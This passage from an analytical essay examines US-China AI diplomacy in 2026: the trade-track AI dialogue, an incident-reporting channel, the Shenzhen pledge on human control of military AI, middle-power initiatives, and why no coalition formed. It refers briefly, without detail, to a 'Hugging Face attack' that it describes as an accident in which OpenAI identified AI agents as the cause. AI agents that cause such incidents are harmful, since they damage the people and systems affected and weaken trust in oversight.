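The two governments nevertheless put AI on the agenda of their trade negotiations. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had prepared for possible agreements at the Washington summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called these talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, so the dialogue had begun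 before the leaders announced it.

On 25 September the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. China published nearly the same text the next day but kept the ordinary term. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions and reports that the announcement followed weeks of calls for regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. The breach probably encouraged some of those calls, so it may have influenced the agreement indirectly. It could also have persuaded officials to add the incident channel to a dialogue they were already planning, but no published account of the negotiations confirms this.

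### Shenzhen and after

The American text promised another exchange "by November", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the same deadline. In October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

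Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought the curbs would test the truce between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to launching a "major military operation". The first version could require a person to approve each target a drone attacks, while the second might require only that a person start the campaign.

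VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and no AI incident had forced them to do so.

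Trump went further the next day and announced "joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details or timetable, and connected the announcement with technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If that connection is right, this change of position, the most striking in the sequence, owed more to the recent outages than to an attack four months earlier. Xi also had reasons to be accommodating. One economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thought China needed Trump's goodwill to stop further export controls.

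The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next dialogue was due on 27 November and would continue within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still suggesting that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have announced that the meeting took place. On 3 December, day 140, Free Press Journal reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

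That isn't necessarily slow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline 235 days after the Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and it began working on day 306, even though that crisis had come much closer to killing millions of people. But the superpowers knew what they wanted the hotline for, whereas American and Chinese officials still have to settle what counts as an AI incident. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has urged them to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones a country must report.

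### Middle powers

Middle powers, meaning countries with some international influence but much less than the United States or China, have also worked together on AI. Their main initiatives grew out of gradual concern and have been slow or non-binding. Canada and France announced plans for a Global Partnership on AI in December 2018 and launched it about eighteen months later, with the United States among the founding members. The partnership's task was to share research and advice.

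The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in February 2023, though no particular incident had prompted them. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. Without a shock, the organisers couldn't keep the support of the two most important countries, even though the meeting was large.

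The Netherlands has since taken the subject up with China directly. On 25 November 2026 the two countries' foreign ministers backed multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to United Daily News's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作* (2026). They were still in dispute over ASML's chipmaking machines, the newest of which American restrictions keep out of China, and over the Dutch government's takeover of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. The Netherlands would be a valuable member of any coalition to slow a leading AI power, but for now it is maintaining relations with both likely leaders, the United States and China.

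Five days earlier, on 20 November, Trump may have given middle powers a stronger reason to form a coalition. He said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States, and announced penalties for those that tried. If he enforced this broadly, many countries would lose planned investment and become more dependent on computing power in America. Such a policy would give them something definite to oppose, unlike an AI lead that grows gradually. But he could exempt friendly countries, and governments may reasonably wait to see whether he means it.

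### Weak shocks or missing institutions

Most responses since January 2025 were national, voluntary or consultative. None was a coalition against a state, and the two leading rivals took the most prominent joint step. The lack of a coalition may be because the events were too mild or because no international body was able to act on them.

The events were mild compared with an invasion. They caused no mass deaths, and in each case a company was responsible. None revealed a government's hostile intentions, which in Walt's theory do much to make power threatening. The Hugging Face attack was an accident, so the natural response was shared rules and warnings rather than a coalition against the United States. On this reading, the events are weak evidence of what states would do if a rival used AI to threaten them.

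The speed of national responses supports the argument that missing institutions held back international ones. An Italian regulator responded to DeepSeek in ten days, and British testers published their results on Mythos Preview in six. No international body had comparable powers over AI. The United States and China had to fit their AI dialogue into trade consultations run by economic officials, where it competes for attention with tariffs and chip controls. A permanent body with agreed definitions could have started work on the Hugging Face attack the day OpenAI identified its agents.

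However, the speed of national responses is slightly misleading evidence of how fast a coalition would act, because blocking an app or publishing a test takes little effort and needs no foreign government's consent. Governments that are alarmed enough can also improvise together, as they did when they drafted the freeze on Russia's reserves over a weekend.

Mild shocks better explain why no coalition formed, because no state had given the others enough reason to form one. Missing institutions probably explain more of what happened after September. Months later, two governments that had agreed to talk still had no confirmed working channel. Governments could do some of the work of building these institutions without another shock. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.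 Officials could write those scenarios in advance, along with a list of incidents to report, much as American and European specialists matched their product codes before Russia invaded Ukraine.
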